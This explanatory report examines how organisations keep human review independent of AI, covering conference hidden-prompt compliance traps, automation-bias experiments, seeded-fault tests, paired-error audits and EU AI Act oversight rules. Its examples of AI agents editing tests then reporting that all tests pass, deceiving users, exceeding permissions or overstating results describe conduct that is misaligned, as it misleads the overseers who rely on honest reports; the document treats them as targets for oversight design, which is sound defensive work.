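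Agarwal and colleagues defend the penalty as a response to a broken promise, and say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, who helped develop the method, told the news site The Transmitter (2026) that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". He said people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-written reviews without any effort.

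The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* criticises the organisers for basing the two policies partly on a survey that only 74 of 500 reviewers answered, and then running a "sting operation" to enforce them. It argues that huge conferences have already made reviewing mechanical, which is why people hand it to machines, and that more rules will make it more mechanical. Some reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey said that unenforceable rules mainly punish honest people. Others said that any permitted use will expand and that only a complete ban is defensible.

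The critics are right that the penalty can't have made the no-AI reviews human-only. It removed about 1.5% of them, while the survey and the classifier both suggest that AI played some part in many more. But trust, which the critics prefer, didn't ensure compliance either. ICML required reviewers to confirm on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy, and some still admitted in the survey that they had broken the ban. For a developer, that confirmation is therefore weak evidence that a review was independent.

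NeurIPS adopted hidden prompts for its 2026 conference, and the dispute grew. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) barred main-track reviewers from using any language model except one the conference would supply for designated papers in a planned experiment. NeurIPS banned all use in its evaluations and datasets track. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the prompts and objected that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called the prompts a "poor mechanism" and said people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the most visible point of failure. Shah maintained that the method works.

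Auer's experience shows that a test of compliance can distort the review it is meant to protect. NeurIPS forbids authors to hide instructions to AI in their papers, and Auer assumed he had found a violation. He initially rejected the first paper for it, and changed his mind only after he found a prompt in a second paper and read about the matter online. The organisers say they have told every reviewer who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers. Reviewers who noticed a prompt but didn't ask may have marked a paper down unfairly.

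NeurIPS separately enforced a rule for authors, who had to write papers for its position paper track substantially themselves. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of the track's submissions (18.4%), mostly because Pangram had flagged at least 80% of their text, and would ask authors to prove their involvement in another 123. In some cases the organisers also relied on authors' declarations of AI use or on their other submissions.

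They had first tested Pangram on ten human-written passages edited in various ways, and it flagged none of the edits that the rules allowed. Ten passages are too few to rule out the 3% error rate that Saha and colleagues found, because a detector with that rate would make no errors on ten polished passages about three times in four.

Saha and colleagues nevertheless think the rejections may be compatible with their results. Pangram splits a long paper into short passages and classifies each one. If its errors were independent, a paper that a model had only polished would almost never have half its passages flagged. But something in an author's style might cause the same error in many passages. Nobody has measured how often that happens, so the 3% can't be converted into an error rate for whole papers.

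For its 2026 conference, ICLR instead let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for what they submitted. It used classifiers only to pick out suspicious papers and reviews, which area chairs then examined for concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. This avoids punishing anyone for their prose style, and it may be the fairest of the three approaches if the aim is good reviews. But it does little for independence, because a reviewer who copies a correct and well-argued verdict from an AI would pass the check without giving the conference a second opinion.

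### Employees and paid raters

Reviewers inside an AI company could lose their jobs for breaking a ban on AI use, so they might follow it more carefully than conference volunteers do. But Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study with 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. The study covers many kinds of work, though, and most employers' rules are probably meant to protect confidentiality more than independent judgement.

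Raters who compare a model's answers are often contract workers, similar to people who do small paid tasks online. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. The study was small, the task suits language models very well, and the models have improved greatly since, so the estimate is a poor guide to current practice.

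Newer evidence hasn't replaced it with a reliable figure. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of the research community, reports widespread concern that crowd workers' use of AI makes data less valid and more uniform, but concludes that little is known about how and when they use it. The rate probably varies with the task. Some respondents thought crowd work would remain useful where people write only short texts or verify something, and rating a model's answers is close to verification.

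People may be less tempted to use AI on such tasks, since picking an answer takes less effort than writing a summary. But compliance is harder to check, because a choice between two answers leaves no prose for a classifier to examine and looks the same whether or not a model suggested it.

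## Which procedures keep part of a review unassisted?

ICML's ban on AI worked only to the extent that reviewers chose to follow it. An organisation can rely less on voluntary compliance if it controls what reviewers see, when they see it and who reads the work. Six procedures do this in different ways, but none blocks all three routes by which AI reaches a reviewer.

| Procedure | AI opinions on the case | AI selection of the material | Carry-over from earlier AI use |
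|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-first procedure | Blocks them until the first verdict | No effect | May increase it |
| Separate double reading | Blocks them only for readers who work without AI | No effect | No effect |
| Staged release of the file | Blocks them until the reviewer has recorded findings | No effect | No effect |
| Random sample of raw cases | Blocks them if reviewers comply | Blocks it within the sample | No effect |
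| Reserved reviewers or regular practice | No effect | No effect | Probably reduces it |
| Controlled workstation with a record | Blocks them on that machine | Records it | No effect |

### Verdict first, AI second

In a judge-first procedure, the reviewer reads the case and records a verdict before seeing any AI output on it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that enforces this order when reviewers evaluate documents such as grant proposals and research papers. Once reviewers finish their own evaluation, the software shows it beside the AI's, highlights the differences, and supports each AI judgement with reasons, excerpts and the guideline it applied. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on a simulated review of one paper, but didn't test whether judging first changed anyone's verdict.

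Earlier experiments tested whether it matters if people decide before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to make meals lower in carbohydrates by swapping an ingredient, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that made them decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it can't show how much deciding first contributed.

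*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested whether it matters if reviewers make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. Judging first seems to make people hold on to their own view without making them better at spotting bad advice. That is a mixed result for someone who wants the most accurate single verdict. In Everett and colleagues' trial with doctors, diagnosis improved whether the doctor's or the AI's opinion came first.

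The main benefit for a second check is that the reviewer's first verdict is recorded. In the CORA experiment, doctors gave up 17 correct answers after seeing wrong AI advice, and storing only the final answers would lose them. A developer who stores both the first and final answers can use the first as the separate check and the final one where a single best verdict is needed.

The procedure can still erode independence in two ways. Reviewers who know that the AI's answer is coming may enter a token verdict and wait for it. If they see the comparison after every case, they could also learn the AI's standards and, after many cases, begin to anticipate its verdicts. DOCUEVAL also lets reviewers influence the AI, because it uses their corrections to improve later AI evaluations. That may make the AI more accurate, but it could also teach the AI the reviewers' mistakes. A developer could avoid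 influence in both directions by withholding the comparison from some reviewers and keeping those reviewers' verdicts out of the AI's training.

### Two readers who do not confer

EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, both judge the case without knowing each other's view, so the first opinion can't anchor the second. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements.

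Separation doesn't protect the readers from a tool they share, so at least one of them has to read without the AI.

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system separately read mammograms from 55,581 women. Images flagged by any of the three went to a joint discussion. The researchers then counted how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

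| Readers whose flags counted | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist found 15 cancers that the AI had not flagged, and the other found 8 more. A developer keeps a separate check to catch what the AI misses. But we can't tell from these figures how many cancers the AI and both radiologists all missed.

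Double reading also takes twice the reading time, and another Swedish trial suggests this may not be the best use of radiologists' time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from 80,033 women. In one group, AI sent most mammograms to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings.

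A screening service has good reason to prefer the arrangement that finds more cancers. But if a developer has to establish what the AI misses, a lone radiologist who sees the AI's marks is a poor source of evidence.

### Releasing the file in stages

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards, seeing features in the unclear Madrid print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

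The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking in 2015. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print by itself and records its features. Only after that step is the suspect's print shown to the examiner, who may revise the earlier findings within limits, documenting any changes. Information that the comparison doesn't require, such as a confession, stays hidden.

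A developer could release an agent's transcript in the same way. The reviewer would start with the user's request, the agent's permissions and the log of its actions, and note what the agent changed. The reviewer would then read the agent's report, and finally the monitoring model's verdict. In the earlier example, the reviewer would read the agent's claim that all tests passed only after recording that the agent had edited a test. A judge-first procedure doesn't offer this protection, because it hides only the second model's opinion, and the reviewer can read the first model's persuasive account from the start.

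The evidence that context sways experts is stronger than the evidence that staged release prevents it. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match years earlier, and told them these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Such a small experiment can show that the effect exists, but not that staged release would have prevented it.

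In a larger study, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) added 3,680 computer-generated lists of possible matches to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Its position affected how often examiners failed to identify it. Examiners also made more false matches near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. The order of a list can therefore influence an expert even when no verdict is attached. A developer who hides the monitor's verdicts but sorts the queue by its suspicion scores is still showing reviewers which items it scored highest, and should shuffle the queue.

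Staged release takes preparation time because someone has to divide each file. A fixed program can separate an agent's actions from its final report, but agents often mix explanations with their actions. If another AI system has to separate the explanations from the actions, it also determines what the reviewer sees first.

### A random share of raw cases

Staging and judge-first rules don't help when an AI system leaves a case out of the queue. So that omitted cases can still reach reviewers, a program can pick transcripts at random from the complete list without reading them, and reviewers can then read the full logs. The draw has to happen before anyone opens the monitor's results, and nobody should be able to swap a long or tedious case for another.

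Reading a random sample of transcripts is a good way to estimate how common a fault is, but probability calculations show that it can easily miss a rare one. If a developer randomly draws 200 of 1,000 transcripts, and 14 of the 1,000 contain a certain kind of fault, the sample will include at least one of the 14 about 96% of the time. If only three contain it, the sample will miss all three about half the time. Reviewers may also overlook faults in the transcripts they read. If they catch 80% of them, about 18 of the 1,000 transcripts must contain the fault for reviewers to have a 96% chance of finding one.

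EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, which can be too late for the people affected. A developer can avoid that by finishing the sample before release. EDPS also recommends checking more of the cases that carry high risk or in which the system has low confidence. This is a sensible addition to the random draw but can't replace it. DeepMind's fact-checking experiment showed that when people are sent only low-confidence cases, they don't see the mistakes an AI makes confidently.

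The main drawback of reading a random sample of raw transcripts is the time it takes, because the logs are long. The sample will also have any gaps that were in the tests that produced the transcripts. If an AI system wrote those tests and none was designed to provoke a certain kind of misconduct, reviewers won't find it however many transcripts they read.

### People who keep working without AI

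Reviewers bring habits from earlier AI use to files they review without it. An organisation can respond by setting aside a few reviewers who never use AI for this kind of judgement, or by having all reviewers practise without it.

Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automated flight systems doesn't reinforce pilots' manual skills. The agency encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, but the alert was advisory and left each airline to decide how much practice was enough.

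In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator to see which skills they had lost. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If reviewers are similar, they should mainly practise interpreting what an agent did, because their ability to navigate a log may last without practice.

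No experiment has shown that practicing without AI keeps reviewers' errors independent of an AI's. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt it, because the doctors worked without AI on some days and their detection rate still fell, though the reasons are uncertain. Practice cases probably also need answers from a source other than the AI. A company could use old incidents whose causes people established through interviews or server records. Using the monitor's verdicts as the answer key would train reviewers to agree with the monitor.

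Reviewers reserved for unassisted work avoid some of this difficulty but create other problems. They are expensive, they may find the work dull, and a group of four can develop shared blind spots. They may also use AI at home. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate people through oversight roles to keep them impartial. Rotation is harder to justify here, because anyone who joins from the assisted team brings the habits the reserved group is meant to avoid.

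### Controlled workstations and a record of exposure

An organisation can enforce these rules more reliably if unassisted reviewers work on a computer with no AI assistant or internet connection. They still need ordinary tools, such as text search. The computer should record which version of the file each reviewer opened, who or what selected it, when each item appeared, and when the reviewer entered or changed a verdict. DOCUEVAL keeps a similar log of reviewers' decisions and their interactions with the system.

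Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean that VioGén is usually right or that officers seldom question it. If officers had recorded their own assessment before seeing VioGén's, auditors could have seen how often they changed it.

Time stamps also help. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine them for signs of inattention. A reviewer who enters a verdict twenty seconds after opening a long log is unlikely to have read it carefully, whatever they ticked on the form.

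Detailed monitoring can make reviewers feel watched and may lead them to try to look busy. A locked computer also doesn't stop a reviewer from photographing the screen and asking a chatbot on a phone. The log records only what appeared on that computer's screen, so it leaves out anything the reviewer heard from a colleague.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems in use, is a useful example of how legislators have tried to protect human judgement from automation. It doesn't govern how a developer reviews a general-purpose model before release.

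The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to deliver a system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. It doesn't require anyone to judge a case before seeing that output. A provider could comply by having overseers judge each case first, but might also try to comply with an on-screen warning.

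Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning isn't enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. They think the organisation using the system should share the explicit duty, which falls only on the provider, because that organisation controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. They also expect enforcement to be difficult. It is seldom possible to prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

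For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14(5) prohibits acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The reason is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified, according to the copy of the recital on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

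Suppose two security officers check a face match from a camera. Each opens the same program, which highlights similar features in the two faces and displays a score of 97%. Each clicks "confirm" without speaking to the other. Whether this satisfies the law depends on what "separately" means in it.

The text of the EU AI Act suggests that a verification still counts if the reviewer uses an AI assistant. Article 14(5) requires two people to separately verify a biometric identification system's match, but it doesn't mention the tools they use. Under Recital 73, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. Neither check can be strictly human-only, because both people have to see the system's match to verify it.

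The purpose of the rule supports a stricter reading. If the program highlights the wrong features, it can mislead both officers in the same way, so the second confirmation gives the wrongly identified person little protection. A court could decide that such a check isn't effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about effectiveness would support that decision, though they don't discuss the two-person rule. On balance, "separately" seems to require two verifications but allow both officers to use the same AI tool. An organisation that wants two sources of evidence has to go beyond the wording and have at least one officer compare the original images without the highlights or the score.

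The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it there is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

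Another provision, Article 6(3)(c), gives some companies a reason to record human verdicts first. It lets a system avoid the high-risk category if it isn't meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers assess this themselves and that it is unclear how anyone could prove the system had no influence. A locked first verdict would be partial proof, since it would show what the person decided before seeing the output and whether they later changed their mind.

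### An illustration with 1,000 transcripts

The following untested example, with invented numbers, combines the procedures for one release decision. A developer has 1,000 transcripts of a new model working as an agent and wants to know whether the model deceived users or exceeded its permissions. A monitoring model has checked all of the transcripts, but nobody has looked at its results.

A simple program draws 200 of the 1,000 transcripts at random. Four reserved reviewers read these in full on controlled workstations, and they don't see the agent's final report until they have recorded what the agent did. Each transcript gets one reader, and 40 of the 200 also get a second who doesn't know the first reader's verdict. At 20 minutes each, the 240 readings take 80 hours, or 20 hours per reviewer. Reading all 1,000 transcripts once would take about 333 hours.

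Five other people review all 1,000 transcripts with AI help. They see passages the monitor selected, since quotations did less harm than verdicts in DeepMind's experiment. They record their own verdict before seeing the monitor's, and they don't know which transcripts are in the random sample. At three minutes per transcript, this takes 50 hours. Every transcript gets an assisted review, and 200 also get an unassisted one.

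The developer then locks all the verdicts and compares the two reviews of the 200, using each reviewer's verdict from before the monitor's appeared.

| Result on the 200 transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Both reviews found no fault | 186 |
| Both found a fault | 6 |
| Only the assisted review found a fault | 4 |
| Only the unassisted review found a fault | 4 |

Neither review is presumed correct on the eight disagreements. A reviewer held in reserve, who hasn't read those transcripts, gets the raw logs, mixed with some on which both reviews agreed, and isn't told which review found what. This reviewer records a verdict before reading either side's reasons. They might, for example, confirm two of the faults that only the assisted review found and three that only the unassisted review found.

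All five are real faults, but the three that assisted review missed have wider consequences. The sample contains a fifth of the transcripts, so assisted review missed an estimated 15 or so faults in the whole set, about 12 of them in transcripts that nobody read in full. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 3 to 43 for the total. Releasing the model after correcting only the three known cases would ignore the rest.

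The developer should therefore decide in advance that one confirmed serious fault of this kind stops the release. Staff would then look for what the three cases have in common, search the other 800 for it, and have the reserved reviewers read another random sample. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. The reserved reviewers have that power only if managers can't overrule the stop to meet a launch date.

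The executives who sign off should read the logs of the confirmed faults and write down a provisional decision before they see any AI-written summary of the results.

The developer can use the 40 transcripts that two unassisted reviewers read to judge how far to trust the comparison. If these reviewers often disagree with each other, a disagreement with the assisted team may reflect a vague definition of deception. The 186 transcripts that both reviews cleared are harder to interpret, because some may contain faults that everyone missed. The developer can learn something about these missed faults only by planting known faults in the set.

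### Work that nobody can judge unaided

The design assumes that a person can understand a transcript in 20 minutes. Some AI work is already too specialised or too long for that, and a reviewer who can't follow it adds nothing by reading it without an assistant. EDPS quotes a version of this objection that Bainbridge made in 1983. She argued that if a computer makes better decisions than its operator, the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

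The objection holds for some tasks as a whole, but a reviewer may still be able to answer smaller questions about them. Suppose an AI agent develops a new method for detecting deception in other models, using mathematics that nobody on the team can follow. A reviewer can't assess the derivation, but they can find out whether people or another model labelled the test cases, whether the agent had access to the answers, and whether its report leaves out failed runs. They can also have someone run the method on 50 new transcripts in which people have established that the model was deceptive. If the agent reported that the method catches 98% of such cases but it catches only 30 of the 50, the reviewer has found a serious problem without understanding the mathematics.

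In other work, a person can similarly check whether a cited document supports a claim, whether an agent changed files outside its task, or whether a safety test measures the danger named in the company's policy. Ordinary software can help with many of these checks without giving an opinion on the case.

People should choose the questions themselves, since experts judged most of the questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own wrong answers unhelpful. The answers may also fail to settle the larger issue, because every part of an argument can pass inspection even when the conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody on the staff can judge whether the conclusion follows, the release record should state that no human checked this.

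## How can an organisation test whether its human review is still independent?

Reviewers can follow every procedure for unassisted review and still miss the same faults as their organisation's AI. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) places tests of oversight on a scale from checklists to experiments on whether overseers catch wrong outputs. A checklist can record that no AI verdict appeared on the reviewer's screen, but not whether the reviewer catches what the AI misses. Testing that requires giving both of them material with known faults and counting which faults each one catches.

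### Why accuracy, agreement and override rates mislead

Organisations can easily collect three other figures, but none measures independence. One is accuracy, which can stay the same even when a reviewer starts missing different faults. In the earlier example, the reviewer who learned to make the AI's errors was as accurate as before, but three times as many faults got past both checks.

The rate at which a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor test of independence, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer catches faults that the AI misses. Suppose the AI catches 900 of 1,000 faults. Anna catches 720 of those 900 and 80 of the 100 that the AI missed. Ben catches 640 of the 900 and none of the 100. If agreement means that the reviewer and the AI both caught a fault or both missed it, Anna and Ben each have an agreement rate of 74%.

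An override rate, the share of AI verdicts that people overturn, can look like healthy scepticism even when reviewers never check for what the AI missed. If the AI flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and a reviewer opens only those and dismisses half as false alarms, the override rate is 5%. The reviewer hasn't opened any of the 900 transcripts that the AI cleared, which include all of its misses.

### Comparing two miss rates

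An organisation can test this directly by grouping known faults by whether the AI caught them, then comparing how often human reviewers missed the faults in each group. If a reviewer is independent, the two rates are the same. In the deference and learned-error examples, they are very different.

| Reviewer | Misses, all faults | Misses, faults the AI missed | Misses, faults the AI caught |
|---|---|---|---|
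| Independent | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Adopts the AI's verdict half the time | 15% | 60% | 10% |
| Has learned the AI's errors | 20% | 60% | 16% |

Researchers already use this comparison on software. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares Pangram 4, a commercial text classifier, with an open model from the same company. On one set of AI-written texts, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts the open model missed, but only 4% of the texts the open model identified. The correlation between their misses was 0.43, close to the 0.42 in the deference example. The paper warns that treating Pangram 4 as a separate source would count the same evidence twice.

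The test needs faults that someone knows about in advance, because nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes this problem in mammography trials. Radiologists don't know which cancers they overlooked, and researchers find out only if a later scan or symptoms reveal them. A developer can avoid this problem by planting known errors, called seeded faults, in the material under review. It should plant them before any AI system selects or summarises the material, because a fault placed directly in the reviewer's queue can't show whether the AI would have left it out.

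The test material also has to include sound cases, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would look perfectly independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that ran its checking software on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. That is a useful control, but 60 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

### How many faults does the test need?

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch the AI's misses using only the faults that the AI missed. If a developer plants 500 faults and the AI misses 10% of them, the test has 50 faults to use. If reviewers miss 60% of those, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true miss rate probably lies between 46% and 74%. This is precise enough to distinguish a very deferential reviewer from an independent one who misses 20%, but a sample of 50 would often be too small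 to distinguish a miss rate of 30% from 20%.

The test needs more seeded faults as the AI improves. If the AI misses only 2% of them, 500 seeded faults leave ten informative ones, and the developer would need 2,500 to get 50. Existing experiments are much smaller. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers inserted 90 mistakes into AI research papers, and an AI checker found 60% of them. If people then read the same papers, the 36 mistakes the checker missed would be the informative ones.

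A developer can save reviewers' time by running the AI on all 500 faults first. People then read the 50 that it missed, a random 50 of the 450 that it caught, and some sound cases. The reviewers' miss rate is still valid within each group of faults. This shortcut suits unassisted review better than assisted review, because people who saw the AI fail on half the faults might stop trusting it. Adding reviewers helps less than adding faults, because the same 50 faults may happen to be unusually hard, however many people read them.

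### The paired-error audit

Hospitals face a similar question when they buy a language model as a second opinion. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit that uses a hospital's own cases instead of planted errors. The clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, then scores both answers against a reference standard it chose beforehand.

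The model mustn't see the clinician's answer either. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 sampled cases from Everett and colleagues' trial. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

Their invented example has 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
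| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. Both are actually wrong in 15, which is 2.1 times as many. The clinician is wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong and 8.6% of those it gets right.

The hospital sets limits in advance for the model's accuracy and for shared errors. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If the margin of error includes the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the hospital has to judge more cases or restrict the model's use.

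At these error rates, an independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. So a hospital that can audit only 1,000 cases will almost never be able to confirm independence, even when it exists. Cases that are hard for everyone can also push a pair over the limit of 1.2. Before they had seen any of CORA's answers, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were wrong on the same cases as CORA about 1.6 times as often as chance would predict, so they would have failed this audit without any influence from the AI.

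Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual. They haven't measured whether errors stay independent once clinicians work with a model, and they know of no published table like the one above that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed model on a hospital's own cases. They want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, and again after every major update. A new version can be more accurate on average but a worse second check if its remaining errors are on cases that clinicians also get wrong.

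The reference standard would be the hardest part for an AI developer to supply. Unlike a hospital, which can often learn later what was wrong with a patient, a developer may never learn whether an agent meant to deceive.

### Separating AI influence from difficulty

Difficulty alone can make the two miss rates differ. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, the software missed 10 of 20 subtle abnormalities on chest X-rays but only 3 of 45 distinct ones, so subtle cases made up most of its misses.

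Suppose someone who has never used the software misses 60% of subtle abnormalities and 15% of distinct ones, whether or not the software caught them. Because the software also misses more of the subtle ones, this person will miss about 50% of the abnormalities it missed and 24% of those it caught. The gap looks like deference to the software, but it comes entirely from differences in difficulty. A developer can control for this by comparing the rates within each level of difficulty, as long as the levels capture what makes an abnormality hard to see.

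Randomly withholding the AI's output deals with the problem more directly. For each seeded fault, a program randomly assigns one reviewer to see the AI's output and another to work without it. Both groups judge the same faults, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them. If reviewers who see the output miss 60% of the faults the AI missed, and reviewers who don't see it miss 20%, the output accounts for the difference of 40 percentage points.

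The developer has to analyse the cases the AI missed separately, since an overall gain can hide a loss on those cases, as it did among the doctors who used CORA. The developer also has to make sure that reviewers actually work without AI when it is withheld. If they were only told not to use it, and as many ignored the instruction as at ICML, the measured difference would shrink.

The result applies only to the display the developer tested. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied a written message beside a mammogram instead of marks on the image, and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer. A new layout or more confident wording could therefore require a new test.

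The developer can also randomly assign reviewers to one of two assistants and check whether they tend to miss the same faults as their assistant. Suppose assistants A and B each miss 10% of 500 seeded faults, and their misses have the correlation of 0.44 implied by Kohli's panel. A then misses about 25 faults that B catches, and B misses about 25 that A catches. If A's users miss 15 of the faults that only A misses and 5 of those that only B misses, while B's users show the reverse pattern, the assistants are influencing the reviewers' errors.

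Both groups read all 50 faults, so again difficulty can't explain this pattern. But both assistants miss about 25 other faults, and swapping can't show whether the assistants cause people to miss those too. Those faults most need a human check, because a second model wouldn't catch them.

### Which tests detect carry-over?

Randomly withholding the AI's output from reviewers would not detect carry-over, where the AI still influences their judgment when they can't see its output. Suppose reviewers have absorbed the AI's standards so well that, without its output, they still overlook 60% of the problems it overlooks. They would overlook about 60% with the output too, so the test would show no effect. A developer could take this as proof that the reviewers are independent when they have lost most of their independence.

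Swapping assistants for a day has the same weakness, but a longer version can detect carry-over. Each group uses a different assistant for several months and then judges the seeded faults without any AI. If the reviewers' errors still resemble their former assistant's, they have learned from it. The comparison would be less clear if reviewers also used other AI systems at home.

| Test | Effect of AI output on the current case | Carry-over |
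|---|---|---|
| Two miss rates during assisted review | Included, but mixed with difficulty | Included, but mixed with difficulty |
| Paired-error audit with unaided verdicts | Excluded | Included, but mixed with difficulty |
| Random withholding | Isolated | Not detected |
| Short swap of assistants | Isolated where the assistants err differently | Not detected |
| Months with different assistants, then a test without AI | Excluded | Detected where the assistants err differently |
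| Unaided tests before and after AI arrives, with a comparison group | Excluded | Detected if only the AI users change |

The last test requires a baseline from before reviewers started using AI, which many organisations can no longer collect. They can still compare current reviewers with people who have used little AI, but those people may differ in age, experience or attitude.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which could reveal lost skill. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible for it explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody can explain an important part, work on it stops until someone can. But the audits wouldn't reliably reveal errors that reviewers have learned from an AI, because a reviewer who has learned to treat edits to tests as routine maintenance could explain that view fluently.

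### What is an approval worth when reviewers share a bias?

A developer that knows its reviewers and its AI share a bias has to decide how much weight to give their approvals. Yang and colleagues designed JABER for this problem in annotation. For each label, JABER jointly estimates whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is affecting the judgements about it.

Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 80% of the time. In JABER's model, the log-odds of approval are then w = 1.39 for a correct label and −w for a wrong one. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to these log-odds. If d = 2w, the log-odds for a wrong label become −w + 2w = w, so reviewers also approve it 80% of the time.

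A method that assumes independence uses a 20% chance of approval for a wrong label and 80% for a correct one, so each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four. JABER does not change the odds between "correct, without bias" and "wrong, with bias", because the approvals are equally likely in both cases. It can then request a new label or refer the case to an arbitrator if the bias is likely to affect the new judgement differently. It weighs the resources this would take against the harm of a mistake.

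In one test case, judges assessed a claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published on that date, but the judges had all read a background note that gave the 22nd, and they wrongly supported the claim. JABER estimated a 76% probability that they were right and sent the case to an arbitrator that hadn't seen the note. The arbitrator corrected the error.

JABER made no errors on the 40 claims in this test, and the version that ignored shared bias made one. Several simpler methods also made none, so the test mostly shows a small saving in cost. All the judges were AI models, so the test can't show how well the method works with people. JABER handles only labels with two possible values. It also needs the reviewers' reliability and the strength of the bias in advance, so it depends on the kind of measurement that seeded faults provide.

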